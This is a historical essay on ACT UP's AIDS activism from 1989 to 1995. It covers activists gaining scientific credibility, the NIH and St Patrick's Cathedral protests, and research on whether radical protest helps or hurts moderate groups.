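In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials to explain why scientists listened to these activists. He concludes that the activists sometimes needed political pressure but also had to become credible, meaning that other people backed their claims, accepted their arguments as knowledge and regarded them as fit to speak about science. He describes four ways they gained this credibility.

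Activists learned the technical language. They typically started with the protocol, or written plan, of a trial that was recruiting patients, then worked back to how the drug acted, how the virus multiplied and how the government chose its studies. Harrington, who had studied German art and film at Harvard, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP's members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, read a foot-high stack of papers about one drug some ten times before it made sense. She decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with a lingo anyone could pick up. Researchers who saw her mohawk and seven earrings expected little, but she found they usually addressed her points once she showed she understood the subject.

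This knowledge helped activists spot problems in a trial's design. Jonathan Wadleigh, who had hemophilia and belonged to ACT UP's Boston chapter, objected to a standard clause that excluded anyone with high liver enzymes. People with hemophilia and people who injected drugs often had liver disease, so the clause kept many of them out without naming either group. Fauci's institute could therefore say, as it did in 1990, that it excluded people only for medical reasons.

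Activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients whom researchers needed. A trial fails if too few people enroll or if participants ignore its rules, and some patients were already lying to get into AIDS trials or secretly taking other medicines. Activists could tell researchers which rules patients would not accept, and they pressed for trials that let participants take other medicines openly. Epstein thinks researchers had to deal with activists both for this reason and because activists could call out hundreds or thousands of angry demonstrators.

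The activists' claim to speak for patients was open to dispute. Most of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and many people with AIDS were not activists. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor in San Francisco, asked what right the activists had to represent a community he also belonged to. Michelle Roland, a former activist who went to medical school, later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

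Some of the activists' arguments were both moral and scientific. Early AIDS trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men, and activists said every affected group deserved a fair chance to get experimental drugs. They also argued, with support from some statisticians, that results from such a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would later take the drug. Researchers who rejected the moral argument still had to answer the scientific one, and they usually replied that a uniform group of patients gives clearer results.

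The scientific argument was weaker than it sounded, because researchers can't learn much about a group by admitting only a few of its members to a trial. *NIAID Responds to ACT UP Allegations and Demands* (Fauci, 1990) reports that the share of women in the federal trials rose from 5 to 11 percent between 1987 and 1989. At 11 percent, a trial as large as the one behind AZT's approval, which had 281 patients, would have included about 31 women, too few to show whether the drug affected women differently unless the difference was very large.

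Finally, activists took sides in an existing scientific argument. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients and strict rules to get a clean result, from "pragmatic" trials, which admit the mixture of patients whom doctors actually treat. The distinction then appeared in a 1986 book on research ethics and later in *AIDS Treatment News*, a San Francisco newsletter that many activists read.

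It gave activists a respectable name for a complaint they already had. Terry Sutton, a patient with an eye infection, wanted to join a trial of a drug he hoped would keep him from going blind. The protocol excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection, which might have biased the results. Shortly before his death in 1989, Sutton said that his roommate was putting off treatment to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial.

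Activists won broader entry rules for trials and more freedom for participants to take other medicines. Statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS research knew that many cancer trials already worked this way, so the activists had allies within the profession. Without any scientific support, they might have failed. Some activists later moved closer to the "fastidious" side, which favored tightly controlled trials. ACT UP had demanded an end to placebo trials in 1988, but by 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed.

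Epstein's account fits what scientists told him. Fauci said some activists had no idea what they were talking about but others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. However, Epstein studied a movement that had succeeded, so he can't show that learning the science would have worked for patients with fewer advantages. He stresses that gay communities included many doctors, scientists and other professionals.

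### The protest at the NIH

In November 1989, members of ACT UP went uninvited to a meeting of the trials group. Harrington (1993), in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, recalls that they did not get a warm welcome. Fauci wanted the researchers to get used to having activists in the room, but many objected. One reportedly asked how they could have a serious scientific discussion with someone from a patients' group who was convinced an unproven drug was wonderful.

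By then Fauci was friendly with several of the activists. The Nation Thailand's *Three decades before coronavirus, Anthony Fauci took heat from AIDS protesters* (2020) reports that he attended an ACT UP meeting in October 1989 and then began meeting the committee's leaders for dinner at his deputy's house. He promised to make the institute more inclusive, but months passed without action. At a dinner in March 1990, Staley told him ACT UP would hold a gigantic demonstration outside his building. Fauci tried to talk the activists out of it.

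About 1,000 people marched onto the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, on 21 May. According to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Storm the NIH*, they wanted faster research, activists on the committees that oversaw it, fewer repetitive studies of AZT and more work on illnesses that affected women and people of color. They set up a mock graveyard, and one man carried a model of Fauci's head on a stick. Staley's affinity group ran through the crowd with smoke grenades in rainbow colors, which made a striking news photograph. Other protesters occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the trials program.

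Staley climbed onto the overhang at the front of Fauci's building, and the police pulled him down and handcuffed him. As an officer dragged him through the first floor, Staley ran into Fauci, who had come down to make sure he was all right. Police arrested 82 people that day.

The protesters' case was harder to explain than it had been at the FDA. Most people could understand the complaint that an agency was withholding a drug from dying patients, but few could judge whether scientists were funding the right studies. The *Washington Post* published an editorial accusing ACT UP of harassing scientists. Fauci told the newspaper that the march was "interesting theater" but "not helpful". Other officials suggested that ACT UP protest at Congress, which controlled the NIH's budget.

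### Concessions before and after the protest

Five days before the march, Fauci had sent colleagues a point-by-point reply to ACT UP's accusations. It shows that the institute had already begun to address some of the protesters' complaints. The share of Black and Hispanic participants had risen from 18 to 28 percent in two years. The institute had also committed $9 million to making trials more accessible to minorities, women, children and drug users. Since July 1989, the number of patients in trials for AIDS-related infections had grown from 703 to 2,065. (The reply gives the increase as 300 percent, but it was 194 percent.) NIAID's *ACTG Highlights*, which Fauci enclosed, adds that some recent trials had looser entry rules and fewer restrictions on other medicines.

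Elsewhere in the reply, Fauci's institute rejected the demand to test 30 new drugs a year as "scientifically indefensible", arguing that researchers should choose drugs on their merits, not to fill an arbitrary quota. It also corrected factual errors, such as ACT UP's claim that the trials group had given children with AIDS no treatments. The group's trials had in fact led to the approval of AZT for children.

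The institute had less to offer on committee seats. It listed several advisory bodies that included patients or their advocates, but the trials group's executive committee was not among them. NIAID's *ACTG Highlights* (1990) names Ramon Torres, a hospital doctor who advised GMHC, as an example of a representative. In January 1990 the trials group had set up a working group of 22 patient representatives to recommend how patients should take part in its work. They were due to present their proposal to the executive committee in May, the month of the protest.

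*History of CABs and HIV Activism* (Campbell and Siskind, 2024), a set of slides for a meeting of HIV researchers, dates the trials group's tenth meeting to July 1990. But the group had met about every four months since December 1987, so July fits the ninth meeting better, and the tenth was probably in November.

| Date | Step toward seats on the trials group's committees | Source |
|---|---|---|
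| November 1989 | Activists attend a meeting uninvited | Harrington |
| January 1990 | The trials group sets up a working group of 22 patient representatives | NIAID |
| March 1990 | Community representatives attend a meeting by invitation | Campbell and Siskind |
| **21 May 1990** | **ACT UP protests at the NIH** | ACT UP Oral History Project |
| June 1990 | Fauci tells Harrington that activists will be admitted | The Nation Thailand |
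| Probably July 1990 | The 22 representatives observe executive committee and scientific sessions | Campbell and Siskind |
| Probably November 1990 | The representatives attend as a formal part of the trials group | Campbell and Siskind |
| By December 1993 | Activists and people with HIV have voting representation on every committee | Harrington |

The activists considered a purely advisory group token participation. They wanted open meetings and votes, and Fauci eventually made the researchers accept both. In return, he reportedly asked activists to tone down their rhetoric, though he said they did not have to become "Uncle Toms".

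Harrington also recalls that Fauci promised in June 1990 to expand the trials to include women of color, drug users and children. The trials had already enrolled 417 infants and children, and drug users made up about 11 percent of participants, so Fauci was at most promising to recruit more of these two groups.

### Whether protest opened the door

Staley says that demonstrations gained ACT UP access and that activists' knowledge, which surprised officials, let them keep it. Fauci says that he had been "pushing and pulling" his colleagues to include activists and that the disruption made this harder. In his memoir, which Campbell and Siskind quote, he calls opening the doors to activists "one of the best administrative decisions I ever made".

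Both men had reasons to tell the story their way. Staley led the NIH protest and later helped found a group that relied on expertise, and his version justifies both choices. Fauci's version presents him as a far-sighted administrator rather than one who gave in to pressure. When they spoke about the protest in May 2020, supporters of President Trump were attacking Fauci over the coronavirus, and Staley was calling activists Fauci's "great defenders". Fauci had been more critical of ACT UP in May 1990, when he complained that it was spreading "inaccurate information".

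They do agree that Fauci already wanted to admit the activists in 1990 and that other researchers were preventing it, which is consistent with the records from before the protest. Expertise had therefore helped the activists gain access to Fauci. Long before the NIH protest, Eigo had argued for parallel track in meetings with Fauci's institute, and the committee had published its research agenda. Earlier protests had also helped, since ACT UP had blockaded the FDA in 1988 and its members had attacked Fauci personally.

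It is less clear whether the NIH protest changed the reluctant researchers' minds. Anderson's *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* quotes Staley's view that it made "very clear to them how important this goal was to us". But Staley was judging his own demonstration, and Fauci feared at the time that it would alienate the researchers further. More likely, the protest helped Fauci overrule them, because he could now argue that keeping activists out would lead to more disruption. This would be an unusual radical flank effect, because some of the radicals outside were also the moderates at dinner.

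The activists would probably have got some official role without the march, because the working group was already preparing its proposal. The march may have helped them get seats on the most important committees, where researchers had resisted them most, although the proposal alone could have had the same result. Staley's explanation also omits that researchers needed patients for their trials, which Epstein identifies as an advantage for the activists. Equally knowledgeable campaigners are easier to ignore if nobody needs their cooperation.

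### Why treatment activists left ACT UP

The 22 representatives who filled the new seats had different aims. They included gay men, women, people of color, drug users and people with hemophilia. Some wanted to discuss how patients would pay for care, which was often a more urgent problem for poor people than the choice of experimental drugs. The established treatment activists thought committees on drug trials should stick to drug trials, and critics called this a "white male" approach.

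One meeting ended in chaos over a planned trial to test whether giving AZT to pregnant women could protect their babies from infection. Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus, most of them white, called the trial unethical and "bad science", partly because it seemed to put fetuses before women. Several African American women who were helping to run the trial denounced the caucus members, and some Black and Latino representatives called ACT UP racist. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 it showed that AZT reduced transmission from mother to child by about two thirds.

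The women had good reason to complain about access. By 1990 men from the Treatment and Data Committee were routinely meeting Fauci's staff, while the Women's Caucus had to hold a sit-in at Hoth's office, threaten another and confront him in front of 5,000 colleagues to get a meeting. In December 1990 the institute held the national conference on women and HIV that the caucus had demanded. The conference was tense and acrimonious. As it ended, three of the women met men from the committee in the hotel lobby who were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Women in ACT UP later proposed a six-month halt to all face-to-face meetings with government officials.

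Harrington could not understand the proposal. He said ACT UP had demanded a seat at the table for years, and now that it had one, some members did not want to use it. Many treatment activists were infected and could not count on living through a six-month halt. David Barr also found it exhausting to run a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room. The new organization, Treatment Action Group, says in its account of the split, *Annals of Crisis*, that infighting was keeping a dozen members from research and treatment while many of ACT UP's leaders and members were falling ill or dying.

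Some activists left ACT UP in January 1992 and founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which was smaller and more exclusive. They continued to use direct action. Five days after the split, eight members chained themselves to trucks at a drug company in Massachusetts to protest the price of an AIDS drug, according to the group's *TAG at Ten*. The main disputes were about who should negotiate, for whom and about what.

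Money from drug companies made the distrust worse. TAG accepted a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome, and Staley said he would take money "from the devil" to save his own life and his friends' lives. Project Inform took $150,000 from the company for computers, and an anonymous leaflet accused the group of delivering its community to "nucleoside slavery", after the class of drugs that includes AZT. Working with officials could provoke similar anger. In *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, activists called him a murderer and condemned Project Inform over an event where he was the guest of honor.

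Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the treatment activists in any fundamental sense. But the activists had come to think more like the researchers, and ACT UP now had its own division between experts and laypeople. A San Francisco activist recalled that when he raised alternative treatments at a meeting of the community representatives, a leading treatment activist told him to leave the room. He thought he was only doing what the treatment activists had done a few years earlier.

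ACT UP also shrank for reasons other than the split. In a study two decades later, 42 percent of the former New York members who took part said that being ready to move on with their lives was among their reasons for leaving, 36 percent cited the group's splintering, and 27 percent mentioned exhaustion.

### The campaign to change the definition of AIDS

Women in ACT UP also ran a campaign that depended much less on friendly relations with officials. Its slogan was "Women don't get AIDS, they just die from it." The CDC had based its list of AIDS-defining illnesses mainly on what doctors saw in gay men, and the list left out conditions that affected only women, such as pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. A woman could therefore die of HIV without being diagnosed with AIDS, and without that diagnosis she could miss out on disability benefits.

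The CDC replied that nobody had data proving that HIV caused these conditions. Activists pointed out that researchers were unlikely to get such data, because they had kept most women who could become pregnant out of trials and did not give pelvic exams to the women they did admit. This argument, like the one about who could join a trial, was both moral and scientific.

The women protested and went to court. They demonstrated at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta in 1990. That October, Terry McGovern, a legal aid lawyer in New York, sued the federal health department on behalf of people with HIV who had been denied disability benefits. Officials could not avoid a lawsuit by refusing to meet.

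In 1991 the CDC proposed to expand its definition of AIDS to include anyone with HIV whose CD4 count had fallen below 200 cells per cubic millimeter of blood. Activists called this inadequate, partly because many poor women never got a CD4 test. The CDC then added three illnesses to the definition: invasive cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and recurrent pneumonia. The new definition took effect in January 1993, and the number of reported AIDS cases more than doubled that year.

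Activists caused only part of the change that Epstein credits to them. Most of the additional cases came from the CD4 threshold, which also suited the CDC because doctors were increasingly using cell counts to decide on treatment. The activists' influence is clearest in the three added illnesses, especially cervical cancer. The CDC did not add pelvic inflammatory disease to the illnesses that define AIDS, but Social Security's new disability rules, issued later in 1993, included it among the infections that could qualify people with HIV for benefits.

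## Public hostility and what it cost moderate AIDS groups

On 10 December 1989, while federal researchers were getting used to activists at their meetings, ACT UP disrupted a Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York, the protest that made it notorious. Politicians, editorial writers and some gay leaders condemned the group, and people in more conventional AIDS organizations worried that the anger would spread to donors and to Congress. Evidence of such damage is hard to find. There is also little firm evidence for the opposite view, common among AIDS workers at the time, that ACT UP strengthened the moderates.

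### A disrupted Mass

Cardinal John O'Connor, the archbishop of New York, opposed teaching about condoms in the city's public schools and held that "good morality is good medicine". ACT UP's members believed that people would die as a result of his opposition. They planned the protest, called Stop the Church, with Women's Health Action and Mobilization (WHAM!), an abortion rights group. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Catholic AIDS Policy Protested in N.Y.; 111 Held*, the organizers also objected to O'Connor's opposition to gay rights laws and his support for Operation Rescue, whose members blockaded abortion clinics. Gay activists had protested at the cathedral since 1987, when O'Connor stopped Dignity, a gay Catholic group, from meeting on church property. In 1988 a judge banned demonstrations inside the building.

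ACT UP publicized the protest in advance. Most protesters planned to stay on the street, while a smaller group would go in with the congregation and hold a silent "die-in" during the sermon, lying on the floor as if dead. Church staff emptied the cathedral after the nine o'clock Mass and searched the bags of everyone arriving for the next one. Plainclothes police sat in the pews. Ed Koch, the outgoing mayor, came to show support for O'Connor.

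The protesters lay down in the center aisle near the start of the sermon, and some chained themselves to pews. Michael Petrelis climbed onto a pew, blew a whistle and shouted "Stop killing us" at the cardinal over and over. Others chanted or tried to read statements, while the congregation recited prayers to drown them out. O'Connor gave up reading his sermon and distributed copies instead. Police carried protesters out on orange stretchers. One man, Tom Keane, went up for communion, took the consecrated wafer, crushed it and dropped it on the floor. Catholics believe the wafer has become the body of Christ, and Keane's act was the main news story for days.

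Police arrested 43 people inside and 68 outside, where one group had lain down across Fifth Avenue. The Los Angeles Times put the crowd at about 4,500, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* gives a figure of over 7,000 outside and several hundred who went in. Prosecutors brought only minor charges. Most of those arrested did community service, and nobody went to jail.

O'Connor could not have met the protesters' broadest demands. At the end of the Mass he said that an archbishop must teach what the church teaches, and that even people who hated its teaching would not respect him if he did otherwise. He could have stopped lobbying officials about condoms in schools, but that would not have satisfied the protesters, who were also protesting about abortion, gay rights and Catholic doctrine.

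### Condemnation and disagreement

President Bush condemned the protest, as did Koch, New York's governor Mario Cuomo and the editorial pages of the major newspapers. Andy Humm, the spokesman for a New York gay rights coalition, called it "stupid and wrong-headed". Some gay people thought that invading other people's worship contradicted their own case for privacy, which was that the state should stay out of their bedrooms.

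ACT UP's members had argued about the plan beforehand. Some thought a protest should not target worshippers, while others cared more about getting attention than avoiding offense. Afterwards, Peter Staley called the protest an "utter failure" and a "selfish, macho thing". Keane said years later that he might not do it again but did not regret it. Petrelis (2009) wrote on the twentieth anniversary that he was still "unapologetic", and that O'Connor had almost invited a protest by imposing his religion on public schools and hospitals.

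At least one member changed his mind about the protest inside the cathedral. The filmmaker Jim Hubbard, who was outside, told the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in 2012 that he had not seen what going in would add, but had since come to think the shock "really worked" because it forced the government and the press to deal with the epidemic. Jeff Stone of Dignity, who was also outside, recalled that many demonstrators felt uncomfortable about the confrontation. But he said his organization had tried quietly for years to soften the church's position, and that the church and the public took notice only after the protest.

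RFE/RL concludes that ACT UP's "gamble paid off", noting that by the early 1990s people with HIV had federal protection from discrimination, the government had an office for AIDS policy and millions of dollars were going into drug research. All of this followed the protest, but the protest probably caused little of it. The Senate had already passed the antidiscrimination bill in September 1989, federal AIDS spending had been rising steeply since before ACT UP existed, and the White House office was created only under a new president in 1993. The article also mentions O'Connor's visits to AIDS patients, but he was already making them before 1989, and he never accepted ACT UP's position on condoms.

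The protest brought ACT UP worldwide attention for the first time, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project, but that attention did not always extend to the group's argument. In 1991 the national public television service canceled a film about the protest by Robert Hilferty, an ACT UP member. When a Los Angeles station showed it anyway, the city's archbishop, Roger Mahony, harshly criticized the station. Keane and Petrelis had made it easy for Mahony to focus on the protesters' tactics. Activists complained in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that he wanted to discuss only those tactics and never the church's campaigns against AIDS education.

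### What the public and Congress did next

We have found no poll that asked Americans about ACT UP or its tactics, though one may exist in an archive. We therefore do not know how many people disliked the group, or whether those who did also turned against AIDS spending. We cannot infer this from polls about AIDS, because a person can dislike the protesters and still want the government to find a cure.

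Gallup regularly asked whether gay relations between consenting adults should be legal. The share who said yes was 47 percent in October 1989, 36 percent in 1991 and 48 percent in 1992. The fall after the cathedral protest is consistent with a backlash. But opinion recovered within a year, while ACT UP was still protesting, and the share had been even lower in early 1987, before the group could have affected it. Any damage to attitudes toward gay people was probably brief.

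Congress had a good opportunity to punish AIDS groups when it considered the Ryan White CARE Act in the spring of 1990. The bill offered money for AIDS care, much of it to the cities with the most patients. The Senate passed it by 95 votes to 4 on 16 May, five months after Stop the Church, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 409*. The debate was heated. In his prayer that morning, the Senate chaplain said few issues were so complicated by "prejudice, fear, and emotion", according to *Toward Passage (1986–1990)*, a history by HRSA, the agency that runs the program. But even the bill's strongest opponent, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, had conceded the day before that it would pass. The House also passed its version by a wide margin. The Bush administration announced its opposition in June, but the bill became law on 18 August.

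The vote does not show that ACT UP helped. Hospitals in several cities were struggling with the cost of the epidemic, which gave senators a practical reason to vote for the bill. They could also honor Ryan White, a sympathetic Indiana teenager who had caught HIV through treatment for hemophilia and whose school had tried to keep him out. He died on 8 April, four days after a Senate committee approved the bill. *Ryan White CARE Act*, a legislative history, gives the bill's title at that stage without his name, so it must have been added between then and the vote. Senators could vote for a bill in his memory without appearing to approve of gay men or of ACT UP.

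Despite the lopsided vote for the program, Congress provided only about $220 million for its first year, roughly a quarter of what the law allowed. Hostility to AIDS activists may have contributed to the shortfall, but so may the federal deficit, which was limiting spending on many programs in 1990.

The Americans with Disabilities Act, which became law in July 1990, is a harder test because Congress came close to weakening it. The act protected people with HIV from discrimination at work. In May the House narrowly adopted an amendment by Representative Jim Chapman of Texas that would have let employers move workers with HIV out of food-handling jobs. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, opposed the amendment because food does not transmit HIV.

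On 24 June, while the dispute continued, Sullivan gave the closing speech at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco. ACT UP members shouted "Shame!", blew whistles and air horns, and threw pennies and condoms until nobody could hear him. He called them "un-American" and said he would not work with them in any way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did AIDS Protest Go Too Far?* (1990).

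The final law left out Chapman's amendment, even though this protest, if any, should have lost AIDS patients a vote in Congress. The law instead told the health secretary to list the diseases that food can spread. Sullivan later complained in POZ's *Bull's Eye* that he had spent the day before the speech defeating the amendment, but his work that day cannot have settled the issue, because the Senate was still voting on it in July. He also said that he "didn't do a thing differently" because of ACT UP. He meant to deny that the protest had achieved anything, but if he was right, it also had not turned him against patients.

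### Whether the moderates gained or lost

By 1990 people in AIDS politics were discussing the radical flank effect without using the term. The Los Angeles Times reported that "the conventional wisdom in AIDS circles" was that ACT UP strengthened moderates by making them look reasonable. Mark Cloutier, who ran the National Public Health Project on AIDS, said he felt "enormously energized" working within the system because he knew ACT UP was there. A Harvard student studying AIDS activism compared the AIDS quilt to Martin Luther King and ACT UP to Malcolm X.

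Others feared the reverse. In the June 1990 television report *Screaming, Yelling, Making a Fuss* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), amfAR president Mervyn Silverman said many people already thought AIDS was getting enough money or too much, and he worried that ACT UP's tactics made them angrier. Cleve Jones, who created the AIDS quilt, supported the group's aims but thought some of its actions were designed "to inflame public opinion rather than inform it". The report also showed a doctor stuck behind ACT UP's blockade of the Golden Gate Bridge, which made him an hour late for his AIDS patients.

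Silverman had good reason to watch for trouble, since amfAR depended on donors. But he described a risk without naming a donor who had left, and Cloutier described his own morale without naming an official who had become more helpful. Their opinions are useful evidence of what each man expected, but little evidence of what happened to their organizations.

A better test would be to compare the moderates' income, access and votes before and after ACT UP's most hated protests. Haines did this with the income of civil rights groups, but nobody seems to have repeated it for AIDS organizations. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because the epidemic was growing and more celebrities were raising money to fight it. Donations to Gay Men's Health Crisis (GMHC) or amfAR could have increased whether protesters helped them or hurt them. The clearest example of a gift from a former target is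 Burroughs Wellcome's 1992 donation to amfAR, but the company also needed clinics to test its drugs.

The record on access is a little better. Sullivan refused to deal with ACT UP in June 1990, but Fauci, whose institute belonged to Sullivan's department, promised the group's members seats on research committees the same month. Fauci had sat beside Staley at the San Francisco conference and praised the activists in his speech. Paul Volberding, a co-chairman of the conference, said after the disruption that nothing would make the scientists go back on their partnership with activists. The main beneficiaries were ACT UP's own treatment specialists, the more diplomatic members of the radical group, so we can infer little from this about GMHC.

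The Washington lobbyists also kept their access. The AIDS Action Council and its allies got the CARE Act through Congress between the cathedral protest and the conference. They had sponsors in both parties and a good cause, and there is no evidence that any senator supported them to avoid dealing with ACT UP. Steve Morin, a gay aide to Representative Nancy Pelosi, thought the protesters at the conference were wrong to stop Sullivan from speaking. He also blamed the administration, because Bush had declined to address the conference and gone to a fundraiser for Helms instead. Morin kept working for the same policies as ACT UP while criticizing its tactics, although a negative radical flank effect should have driven away allies like him.

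Opponents of gay rights did not need ACT UP as an excuse to attack moderate AIDS groups. In October 1987, when ACT UP was seven months old, Helms showed senators safer-sex comics from GMHC and proposed barring federal money for AIDS education that promoted or encouraged homosexual activity. The Senate agreed, 94 to 2. GMHC was the most established AIDS charity in the country and had paid for the comics with private donations. Helms already considered its message radical, which fits Haines's point that whether a group counts as moderate depends on its audience. In 1992 GMHC got some relief through a lawsuit, when a federal judge struck down the CDC's rule against "offensive" AIDS materials.

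Several years later, two of ACT UP's targets gave POZ different verdicts on the group. Bush said he had "no respect" for its "extreme tactics" and that its 1991 demonstration near his holiday home in Maine had put off everyone who saw it. Koch thought the protesters had treated him unfairly and had hurt themselves by invading the cathedral, but on balance he called ACT UP "an important and positive lobbyist". Neither man mentioned harm to moderate organizations.

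### Experiments on disruptive protest

Psychologists have since tested these ideas. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Participants learned about protests by groups including animal rights activists, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. The protesters were either fairly restrained or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property.

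In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, those who reacted badly to the protest also became less supportive of the cause. People's earlier opinions about the issue made little difference. According to the researchers, support fell because observers thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and no longer saw them as people like themselves.

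These experiments did not measure effects on moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one organization whose tactics were either peaceful or radical, and then about a second, moderate organization, whose description was the same for everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical organization blocked traffic and office entrances, and poured animal blood on streets and delivery trucks. In the second, on climate change, the radical organization damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

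Participants liked the moderate organization slightly better if they had first read about radical tactics. The table gives their average answers. The two experiments used different scales, so the last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Response to the moderate organization | After peaceful tactics by the other group | After radical tactics by the other group | Difference in standard deviations |
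|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If we randomly paired people from the two conditions, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more in about 54 of 100 pairs. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

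Radical goals affected the moderates much less than radical tactics did. In the climate experiment, a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year did not change how participants judged the moderates. This matters for AIDS because ACT UP and the moderates both wanted more research and care but used different tactics. Support for the moderates rose most when the other group combined radical tactics with a moderate goal, although the difference between the combinations could be due to chance.

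Unlike Feinberg and colleagues, Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for the broader cause. They warn that their design favored a positive result. Participants read about the moderates immediately after the radicals, which made the contrast obvious, and no opponent told them the two groups were the same. Helms regularly did this to AIDS groups, lumping them together as homosexual activists.

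James Ozden's *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of the earlier experiments, also objects that every participant in an experiment reads about a protest, whether it is peaceful or extreme. Outside the laboratory, few people hear about a peaceful march, so a disruptive protest may win more supporters overall because it reaches more people. This objection is stronger for an obscure cause than for AIDS, which was already well known. ACT UP could still use publicity to explain a particular drug or rule, but crushing the wafer did not do that.

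Studies of real protests have less consistent results. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, examined 2,376 articles and 225,121 readers' comments from eight German news outlets. They studied how coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked roads, affected opinions of Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. They used a language model to rate each text's attitude to Fridays for Future and checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

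When outlets had published more about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, their articles were friendlier to Fridays for Future than past coverage of Fridays for Future alone would have predicted. Commenters at left-leaning outlets were also friendlier than predicted, while those at right-leaning outlets were less friendly. Over longer periods these effects disappeared, except that commenters at left-leaning outlets became somewhat less favorable than expected. People who comment on news sites are an unusual group, but the study suggests that a radical flank can help moderates with one audience and hurt them with another.

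Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, distinguish harm to a movement from harm to its demands. They studied the British group Just Stop Oil, whose members threw soup at a Van Gogh painting and interrupted sporting events. The group got far more coverage than Greenpeace, but newspapers mostly treated its protests as a story about unrest and crime. They found that the group had not turned the public against climate policy. Its effect on support for climate activism was less clear. In July 2024, courts sentenced five members to between four and five years in prison. ACT UP members had faced much lighter penalties, often only fines or community service.

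The distinction fits what happened after the St Patrick's protest, when widespread anger at ACT UP did not stop Congress from funding AIDS care. But none of these studies is a close match for the AIDS movement. Climate activists can irritate people but do not face the stigma that AIDS patients did.

Stigma could change the results in either direction. According to Feinberg and colleagues, extreme protest reduces support because observers stop identifying with the protesters. Many Americans had never identified with gay men who had AIDS, so ACT UP may have had less support to lose. The writer Paul Monette, who had HIV, made this argument after the San Francisco protest. "We don't have 'many supporters,'" he said, describing the country's attitude as "vast, vast apathy".

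However, the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support because participants could tell them apart from the radicals. A person who disliked all gay organizations might not have bothered to distinguish between them. The hostile German commenters became less friendly to Fridays for Future, which suggests that the contrast may fail with such an audience. Monette was exaggerating, because most Americans told Gallup that people with AIDS deserved compassion. ACT UP therefore had some sympathy to lose, though no experiment can measure how much it lost.

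### Officials, legislators and voters

Public hostility did ACT UP little harm, and a common explanation is that the group mostly needed concessions from people who did not depend on public approval. An FDA commissioner is not elected, and a drug company can sell to patients and their insurers even if churchgoers dislike the protesters outside its offices. The Los Angeles Times' *New Fronts in the AIDS War* lists several early concessions of this kind. In Boston, for example, the insurer John Hancock began to pay for a drug that prevents AIDS pneumonia after ACT UP members blocked an entrance to its headquarters.

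The ban on HIV-positive visitors to the United States seems to support this explanation. Helms had written the ban, and many organizations boycotted the San Francisco conference because of it. After months of protests, the administration lifted it for people attending the conference. ACT UP wanted the ban lifted entirely, which required Congress to cooperate. Instead, Congress voted in 1993 to write it into law, and it stayed in force until 2010.

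But legislators did not always refuse. Congress passed the CARE Act and the disability law in the year ACT UP was most notorious. Los Angeles County's elected supervisors sped up the opening of a 20-bed AIDS ward after ACT UP held a week-long vigil at the hospital. The content of a request seems to have mattered to legislators at least as much as who made it. They were willing to pay for hospital beds and medicine, which they could defend as help for the sick, but they balked at anything that looked like approval of gay sex, as GMHC learned in 1987.

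The same division appeared in 1995, when the CARE Act came up for renewal. According to the Congressional Record, Helms proposed an amendment to stop the program's money from being used for the "promotion or encouragement of homosexuality or intravenous drug use". The Los Angeles Times' *'Moralists' vs. the AIDS War* warned that the amendment defined promotion so broadly that a clinic could lose money for describing homosexuality as normal or healthy. The Senate added the amendment to its bill. The Spokesman-Review's *Despite Helms, Ryan White Act Extended* reports that senators then renewed the program by 97 votes to 3. Most senators were willing to keep funding AIDS care, which received $633 million that year, but many also accepted restrictions on what recipients could say about gay people.

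In September 1991, Staley and other activists covered Helms's house in Virginia with a giant inflatable condom, having made sure that he was out. The protest got a lot of publicity, and Staley later wrote that Helms "never proposed or passed another life-threatening AIDS amendment", according to The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered*. But the 1995 amendment shows that Helms had not given up, and it is an obvious counterexample to Staley's claim, unless Staley thought that cutting off AIDS services for gay men was not life-threatening.

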